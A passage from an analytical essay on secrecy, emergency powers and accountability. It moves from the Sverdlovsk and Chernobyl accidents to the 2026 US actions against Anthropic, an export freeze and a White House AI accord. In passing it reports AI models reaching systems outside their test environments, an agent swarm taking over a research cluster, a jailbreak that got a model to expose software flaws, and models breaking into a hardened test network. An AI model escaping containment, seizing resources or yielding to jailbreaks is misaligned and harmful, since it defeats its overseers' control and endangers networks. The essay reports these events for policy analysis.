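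The pretext explanation has another weakness. If governments' abuse of emergency powers caused the extra deaths, those deaths should occur mainly where governments declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference between disasters with and without a declaration, though they could estimate the effect of declarations only roughly.

This result is good evidence against the claim that these powers save lives, but weaker evidence that they increase deaths. It also concerns rights more than accountability, because the power to suspend basic rights accounts for most of it. A government can restrict movement after a flood while parliament sits and newspapers report on the government's actions.

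### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The clearest evidence that secrecy itself can cause deaths comes from two accidents in the Soviet Union. The first happened on 2 April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. A military compound there made anthrax spores for weapons, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, one crew removed filters from a drying machine and the next crew started it without knowing they were missing. Spores escaped through a chimney for about three hours. The commander told the defence ministry in Moscow, which ordered him to keep quiet.

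Local doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients.

| April 1979 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | The compound releases the spores |
| 4 | The first recorded victim falls ill |
| 5 | Livestock begin to die of anthrax south of the city |
| 7–8 | Hospital doctors notice a cluster of sudden deaths, apparently unaware of the dead animals |
| 10 | A pathologist, Faina Abramova, recognises signs of anthrax in a body |
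| 11 | A laboratory confirms it; at least 21 people have died |
| 12 | One hospital starts to take most suspected cases |

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks. Of the 50 dead whose first day of illness is known, 27 fell ill on 12 April or later, at least ten days after inhaling the spores. Early antibiotics might have saved some of them.

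Even after the diagnosis, officials said the anthrax came from contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, and inspectors burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. Guillemin (2002) recounts in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* that health teams gave antibiotics only to victims' households. That would have made some sense if families had shared infected meat, but the people in danger were those who had been downwind of the compound. Guillemin calls the response thorough but too late to help most victims.

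The KGB, the Soviet secret police, confiscated the hospital records. Abramova hid her notes and tissue samples, which later helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores. Foreign experts had little evidence beyond the official account. Meselson and some of his later co-authors heard that account in 1988 and found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

In 1992 they were able to investigate in the city. They obtained a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and Guillemin asked relatives where each person had spent the day in early April. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the compound. Five who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military classes next to the compound that began on 2 April. Airport weather records showed that 2 April was the only day between the start of the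 classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the strip. Six villages where animals had died lay further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.

The secrecy did little for public safety. It mainly protected the government from having to admit that it had broken the treaty.

### The reactor flaw before Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 stemmed partly from an older flaw in the reactor's design. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most of the rods. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when a rod came down from its highest position and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency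 shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power at first.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1992) includes a Soviet commission's account of how much experts had known. After an accident at an RBMK reactor in Leningrad in 1975, officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. A ministry commission recognised that the design was at fault and wanted a faster shutdown system, but nobody told the staff of other RBMK plants the real causes. In late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the effect of the rods.

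The chief design engineer told the other plants about this second discovery and said that he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he never imposed the limit. Many experts apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was forgotten. A KGB report of May 1983, listed in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019), called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants dangerous.

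On the night of the accident, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods for a test. Their instructions required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 in the core, but they thought this rule was for keeping the power even and did not know that it also affected whether they could shut the reactor down safely. Later research found that with the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The IAEA's advisers think this effect was probably decisive, but they still criticise the operators for breaking the rule and changing the test as they went along.

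At a meeting in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation did not mention the flaw in the rods. Its leader, Valery Legasov, said that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this explanation and did not revise their account until 1992. But within six weeks of the explosion, the Soviet authorities had already announced changes to the other RBMK reactors, including keeping rods further inside the core, which they could have done in 1983.

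### Why secrecy made the accidents worse

To correct an error, people must know about it and have the power to act. The doctors in Sverdlovsk could prescribe antibiotics but did not know that people had inhaled anthrax. The operators at Chernobyl could have kept more rods in the core but did not know why it mattered. The reactor's designers knew about the flaw, but no independent body could make them fix it. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for designing the reactor. Publishing the flaw might not have been enough to get it fixed without a stronger regulator.

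This is the loss of learning that Bovens and his colleagues warn about. By contrast, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the American authorities and industry made far-reaching changes to reduce the risk of another. The IAEA's director general wrote in a foreword to the 1992 report on Chernobyl that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

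Two Soviet cases cannot show how often secrecy makes accidents worse. The Soviet Union had almost no independent press, courts or opposition, so a democracy that kept one programme secret would still have more ways to discover a mistake. Successful secrecy also leaves fewer records for historians. But secrecy can do harm in the same way under any type of government, because engineers cannot repair a weakness they don't know about.

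### No nuclear war since 1945

Nuclear weapons are better evidence for accepting less accountable control. No state has used one in war since August 1945, although several have fought wars while holding them. If deterrence explains this, the weapons have provided stability, in the sense of avoiding nuclear war, while the public has had very little say in how they are controlled.

Showing that weak accountability contributed to safety is much harder. Every nuclear state that Born and colleagues studied leaves the decision to use the weapons to its head of state or government, so there is no group of states with stronger checks to compare them with. Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that some weapons would survive an attack and that someone would fire them. Hiding submarines supports that belief, but freeing a president from questions about a first strike does not. Presidents who thought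 about using nuclear weapons may also have held back partly because they expected the public to judge them afterwards, in which case accountability helped restrain them.

The period without nuclear war is also too short to prove that the system is safe. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would be about 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be nearly 20 per cent.

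The evidence is better for strict custody, meaning physical and procedural control over who can handle or fire a weapon. Coded locks, which early American bombs lacked, and central control of the codes make it much harder for a rogue officer or a thief to set off a weapon. Requiring two people to act together protects against one of them going mad or changing sides.

But custody is different from accountability. A lock stops anyone without the code from firing the weapon, whether or not the person with the code is accountable to anyone. It would also work if it required one code from the president and another from the leader of the legislature. Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk had guarded gates, but it wasn't accountable to the people living around it.

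Legislators helped bring about coded locks on American nuclear weapons. In 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. The committee pressed for better control without publishing any bomb designs, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. In this case, accountability to a small, security-cleared group made custody stricter.

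### Civil war and regimes in the middle

Governments also promise domestic order in return for weaker checks on their power. *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre et al., 2001) examined civil wars between 1816 and 1992 using the Polity index, which rates countries from fully autocratic to fully democratic. Countries at both ends of the scale had few civil wars, while those in the middle had the most. Regime change itself raised the risk, but countries in the middle remained more prone to civil war even after they had had time to stabilize.

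If this is right, a democracy that removes many of its checks may become less orderly. It would lose the peace that full democracies enjoy, and it wouldn't gain the peace of a harsh autocracy unless it became one. Hegre and his colleagues also found that autocracies were less stable than democracies, so an autocracy's peace is less likely to last.

James Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, found a serious flaw in the Polity index. Two of its components record whether political competition is "factional", a category that can include violence and even civil war. Countries with this rating tend to fall in the middle of the scale. Researchers who used the index to predict civil war were therefore partly using political violence to predict it.

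Suppose there are 100 countries, and their institutions have no effect on civil war. Ten already suffer factional violence, and half of those fall into civil war, compared with a tenth of the other 90. The ten violent countries score in the middle of the index, along with 20 peaceful ones.

| Invented figures | Countries | Civil wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 30 | 7 | 23% |
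| Both ends of the scale | 70 | 7 | 10% |

Middling regimes look more than twice as dangerous, although their institutions cause none of the difference. When Vreeland removed the two parts from the real index, the link between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. Bjørnskov and Voigt used his corrected version to measure democracy in their study of disasters.

Vreeland's criticism removes a reason to think that partly dismantling democracy leads to civil war, but neither it nor the original study shows that weaker accountability brings order. In the original study, full democracies were among the most peaceful countries. Both studies also compare whole political systems, and a democracy's score would barely change if it put a single technology under less accountable control but left its elections and courts alone.

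## How the United States controlled frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the US executive branch intervened in frontier AI three times without a new law from Congress. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, the Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models in June, and the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies in September. Courts stayed open and elections went ahead, so all three interventions happened inside a working democracy. Officials promised stability in the form of protection from catastrophe, whether from a military system that fails in wartime or from an attack that AI makes easier.

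### The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

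The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first option would treat the company as a danger to national security, and the second would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

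The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The department wrote down its reasons afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memo on 2 March warning that the company might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were very close to a deal. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

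Hegseth had used two laws at once, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
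| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, and in August she ruled against them for good. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond before the penalty took effect. She also found that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not an open dispute over contract terms. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

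Her case is a good test of Posner and Vermeule's argument that judges know too little to correct the executive on security. Anthropic's staff said in sworn statements that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this. On 17 March Michael had repeated his warning about a shutdown in mid-operation, but his next statement, a week later, covered only the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and their case then rested on whether the government could trust Anthropic.

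Other faults could be spotted without technical knowledge. Before Hegseth could exclude a company under Section 3252, he had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent the committees identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael's office provided it instead.

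The government later filed the entire record on the court's public docket, so secrecy did not prevent it from showing Anthropic the memo before Hegseth signed the designation. The government also did not show that the danger was too urgent for a hearing. Claude had been on government systems for well over a year, and both Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase it out.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

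The other designation stayed in force while Anthropic fought it. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges thought the risk of a court managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict outweighed the financial harm to one company. In June, the Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed the designation, Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

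In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The case depended on the words "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas counted ordinary model training as manipulation because Anthropic uses it to stop Claude from doing certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why.

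On this reading, the Pentagon needed only a reasonable fear that Claude would fail when the military relied on it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas cited as evidence Claude's refusal of some requests from government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. He concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might not engage when it should.

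The evidence looks thinner in Lin's account of the same incidents. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about it, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that he had no objection. The ban on the two uses was also a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it in the military version. Katsas could still be right about a future version, since Anthropic could train one to refuse, but that version would have to pass the Pentagon's tests and then refuse in battle.

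How much this matters depends on how closely a court should review the government's decision. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. This is close to the deference Posner and Vermeule recommend.

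The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the 2018 law requires before an exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges called this a harmless error, and Anthropic's later petition quotes them saying that the missing steps would not have changed the decision. This rule is troubling for accountability because an official who has firmly made up his mind can more easily show that a hearing would have changed nothing.

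Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

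Henderson did not need to decide whether the designation was retaliation, but Lin and Katsas did, and they disagreed. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when he rejected its contract term.

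Lin noted that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk. Lin also noted that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and carried out the threat the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

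Amodei rejected the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement, so the timing of the Pentagon's response does not show which one prompted it. The breadth of the measures is better evidence, because a government worried only about military software had no reason to remove Claude from the housing finance agency or to stop a defence contractor from using it to write advertisements. The exclusion that Katsas examined was narrower and easier to explain by the contract. Both judges could therefore be right about the measures in front of them, although Hegseth made both designations on the same day and on much the same record.

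For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

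Even a complete victory would come late, because the Pentagon had set 30 September, five days after the ruling, as its deadline to stop all use of Anthropic's products.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days earlier. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks.

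In the letter, according to Business Standard, Lutnick cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why these models needed a licence. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. An online service seldom knows its users' nationality, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

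The reasons came out afterwards, mostly from unnamed people. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a possible "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards that would let the model reveal weaknesses in software. They told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with officials on the day of the order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that the company's recklessness in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The administration denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by writing that every passing day proved he had been right to expel Anthropic from his department.

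The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and anyone who learned the method could have used it the same evening. A temporary suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Officials also had a reason not to publish the method. But Amazon had already shared its findings with Anthropic, so explaining the concern to the company in private would have disclosed nothing new.

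The order was also a poor fit for the danger. It left American users free to exploit Fable 5, and only Anthropic's decision to shut the models down for everyone stopped them. The freeze did not cover OpenAI's leading models, which had shown comparable abilities. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for release a few days earlier. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said that export control was badly suited because it shut out allied governments just when they needed the models for cyber defence. She added that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks.

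Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. According to MeriTalk, the company said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and repair the flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all releases of frontier models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, took much the same position.

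Anthropic's formal recourse was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the order. American export control law exempts such decisions from the main statute under which courts review agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. In practice, Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

Lutnick's letter kept the restriction in force "until further notice" and set no standard for lifting it. One official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off. The controls must have ended, because Michael later spoke of using them again, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was rating a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. Knowing what Anthropic had to do or promise in return would show every other developer how to avoid the same treatment.

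The interior minister's sealed order at the water plants would have worked much the same way, except that Anthropic was free to tell the public. People knew within hours that the order existed, but not what the evidence for it was or who outside the department had checked it.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed tests in which models reached computer systems outside the test environment. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that the two-page text recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

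- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

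The design has strengths. People other than the engineers who built a model would look for its faults, and the directors could not easily claim that nobody had told them. Companies can also start at once, whereas a statute might take years and be out of date by the time it passed. But every report goes no further than the company's own board. The text does not require the auditor to publish anything or tell a regulator, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law.

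The Cato Institute objects that the agreements of 2026 define the companies' duties but not the government's. No document specifies which agency decides whether a company has kept its word or what counts as a breach. Yet Michael, by then vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato argues that a promise is hardly voluntary if an official can punish a company for refusing to make it. A president could also use these powers against a company he considered "too woke". Trump had used that word about Anthropic in February, in the post where he ordered agencies to drop its products.

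Cato goes too far in saying that a company cannot bring such actions before a court. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in two courts and won in one. Cato's complaint is much stronger against the June order, for which the government gave no written reasons that a judge could examine. Cato's proposed limits on state emergency powers would help here too, especially its demand for published findings that outsiders can verify.

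### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the government is that the people who make decisions in war should answer to voters. If Claude is part of a missile defence system and refuses to fire, people may die because of a choice made by a few executives whom no soldier or voter can remove. A general answers to the president, and the president to Congress and the voters. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the D.C. Circuit's view that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

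Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument that elected officials should decide therefore supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which nobody disputed, but does not justify a boycott that no statute allowed. Allowing "all lawful uses" is also only as democratic as the law behind it. If Congress has not considered what AI can do with the personal data of millions of Americans, that standard leaves the executive to decide how to use AI on that data.

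Critics fear that officials will use unexplained orders against people who disagree with them. Such an order can deter others from dissenting even if its target has done nothing wrong. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and 38 people who work in AI told her that the government's actions were discouraging professional debate about the technology's risks. When Lin asked whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Oppenheimer's colleagues drew a similar lesson when he lost his security clearance.

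If a developer releases a dangerous model or sells it to an abusive government, someone outside the company needs the power to stop the developer. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation accept this, though both criticize the June order. They object to the order because it lacked reasons, standards and review.

### How accountable is the company?

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has some merit. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed who would control the company. Fortune described the arrangement that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share owned by their own company, enough to outvote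 all other shareholders combined.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing control. Their control ends only once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trustees cannot directly own Anthropic stock, which gives them some independence from its profits. They can also replace most of the directors, so there is a forum that can impose consequences, but the public does not choose the trustees.

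This structure could protect a safety rule from shareholders who want higher profits, but it would protect a bad decision equally well. The accord's fourth layer does little to change that, because the committee at the end of the chain is part of a board that neither the public nor ordinary investors control.

Anthropic answers to others in narrower ways. Customers can leave, courts can hear claims against it, and securities law now requires it to disclose a good deal. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal alone could not deprive the military of AI. A government order binds everyone it covers, and they cannot turn to a rival instead. The government's power to forbid therefore needs stronger checks than a company's power to decline a sale, although that difference would shrink if one company had a model that nobody could match.

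### The three parts of accountability

The columns of the table below are Bovens's three parts of accountability. The Pentagon's designation has two rows because the lawsuits changed it so much.

| Decision | Explanation | Questioning | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation, before the lawsuits | Weak: social media posts, then a letter without the underlying memo | Weak: no hearing beforehand, and letters to Congress that left out the required discussion | Weak: the Pentagon reviewed itself |
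| Pentagon designation, in court | Strong: the government filed its record in public | Strong: judges tested the evidence in both cases | Partial: one court struck down the broadest measures, the other upheld the exclusion |
| June export order | Weak: no reasons in the letter, later remarks by unnamed officials | Weak: private talks with the department that issued it | Weak: no independent body with a clear power to lift it |
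| White House accord | Partial: a public text, but no duty to publish audits | Partial: auditors and directors can ask, the public cannot | Weak: no legal penalty for companies, no limit on the government |
| Anthropic's control of its models | Partial: published policies and a share filing | Partial: trustees, directors and courts | Partial: trustees can replace directors, but voters and ordinary shareholders cannot |

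An elected government is more accountable than a company only if voters, legislators or judges can find out why it acted. In March they found out because Anthropic sued. Anthropic could afford two cases at once, and outside groups filed 15 briefs in the D.C. Circuit alone. A small firm with one government customer would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, in which case no judge would have read the four-page memo.

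## When AI governance presents the choice

A government that takes exceptional control of AI will usually say that the danger left it no choice. That is true only if six conditions hold together:

- Many people have, or soon will have, a capability that could cause a catastrophe.
- There is less time to act than a legislature needs.
- The evidence of the danger is too dangerous to publish.
- A bottleneck, such as the supply of advanced chips, makes central control feasible.
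- Rivals would gain a serious advantage from any delay.
- No less restrictive measure would work.

The choice arises only if AI has a dangerous capability and there is a bottleneck through which the government can control it. Even then, the government can protect people and remain accountable to them if there is time to pass a law or a milder measure would work. Rivalry matters because halting development while legislators deliberate may let rivals get ahead. These conditions may hold for a single model at a particular moment, as they perhaps did when the Commerce Department issued its June export order, without holding for AI in general.

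### Attacks on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had separate systems for offices, management and research, with protected internal traffic and software on each machine to block intruders. The models had to take control of the research systems. They could reach the network but had no login details, and AISI had not planted a way in.

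| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row if its true success rate on this network were under about 78 per cent. If other networks were no harder, attacking a thousand of them would cost about $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

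The test conditions differed from those on real networks in important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and no human defenders were watching. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

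The capability is not yet widely available. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's point that developers put safeguards on frontier models and monitor their use. Those protections disappear once a comparable model's weights are public, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

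If the same gap applies from December, a comparable open model would arrive between April and July 2027. AISI cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute now thinks they may do so in 2027. Many people could therefore soon be able to break into ordinary companies. That would be serious, but far short of the devastation Bostrom has in mind, unless attackers could do the same to power grids or hospitals across a whole country.

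### Is there time for a law?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks legislation is dangerously slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to act. AISI's experience suggests that even specialists underestimate the speed. It spent five months building its Zero Energy cybersecurity test and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. The interior minister's bill would take four months to pass, so even a fast parliament could use up most of the time before an open model catches up.

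But a legislature can avoid starting again with each model by deciding in advance who may suspend a release, for how long and on what evidence, as Ackerman proposed for terrorist attacks. It has also had enough warning to pass a law. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported that OpenAI's leaders called in May 2023, three and a half years ago, for an international body that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment.

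In the United States, the main obstacle to binding AI rules is a disagreement between the president and Congress. After the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast on AI policy, calculated the votes needed to pass an AI bill. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The bill would need 60 senators to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is probably achievable. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. A president who vetoed such a bill would have a weak case for citing the lack of a law as a reason to act alone.

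Wiblin expects a shocking incident to change the vote, and wants people to draft good legislation before it happens. He predicts the public will be angry enough after the incident to welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. Anyone who wants the law to limit the government as well as the companies should write those limits into the draft now, because few legislators will ask for them in the week of the incident.

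### Is the evidence too dangerous to publish?

AISI told the public how often the models succeeded, what the attacks cost and which defences were missing. Those facts help a legislator judge the danger but are of very little use to an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does the same on a larger scale, with findings on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities from tests of more than 30 systems.

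The American government has disclosed less about the same technology. The benchmark in Trump's June order is classified, and in August the administration refused to publish its framework for regulating access to frontier models, according to Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* (August 2026). The test of technical necessity applied to nuclear secrecy leads to a similar conclusion here: if one government can publish its general findings, another has no technical need to hide its own.

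Some evidence has to stay secret. Describing a flaw is dangerous until it is repaired, and describing a method for making a pathogen may be dangerous indefinitely. A judge or a cleared committee could still read either description. Much of the other hidden information is commercially sensitive. Wiblin would have Congress ask the companies under oath what models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and how a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. Commercial rivals would also like to know these things, which justifies closing the hearing to the public but not forgoing it.

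### Chips and uranium

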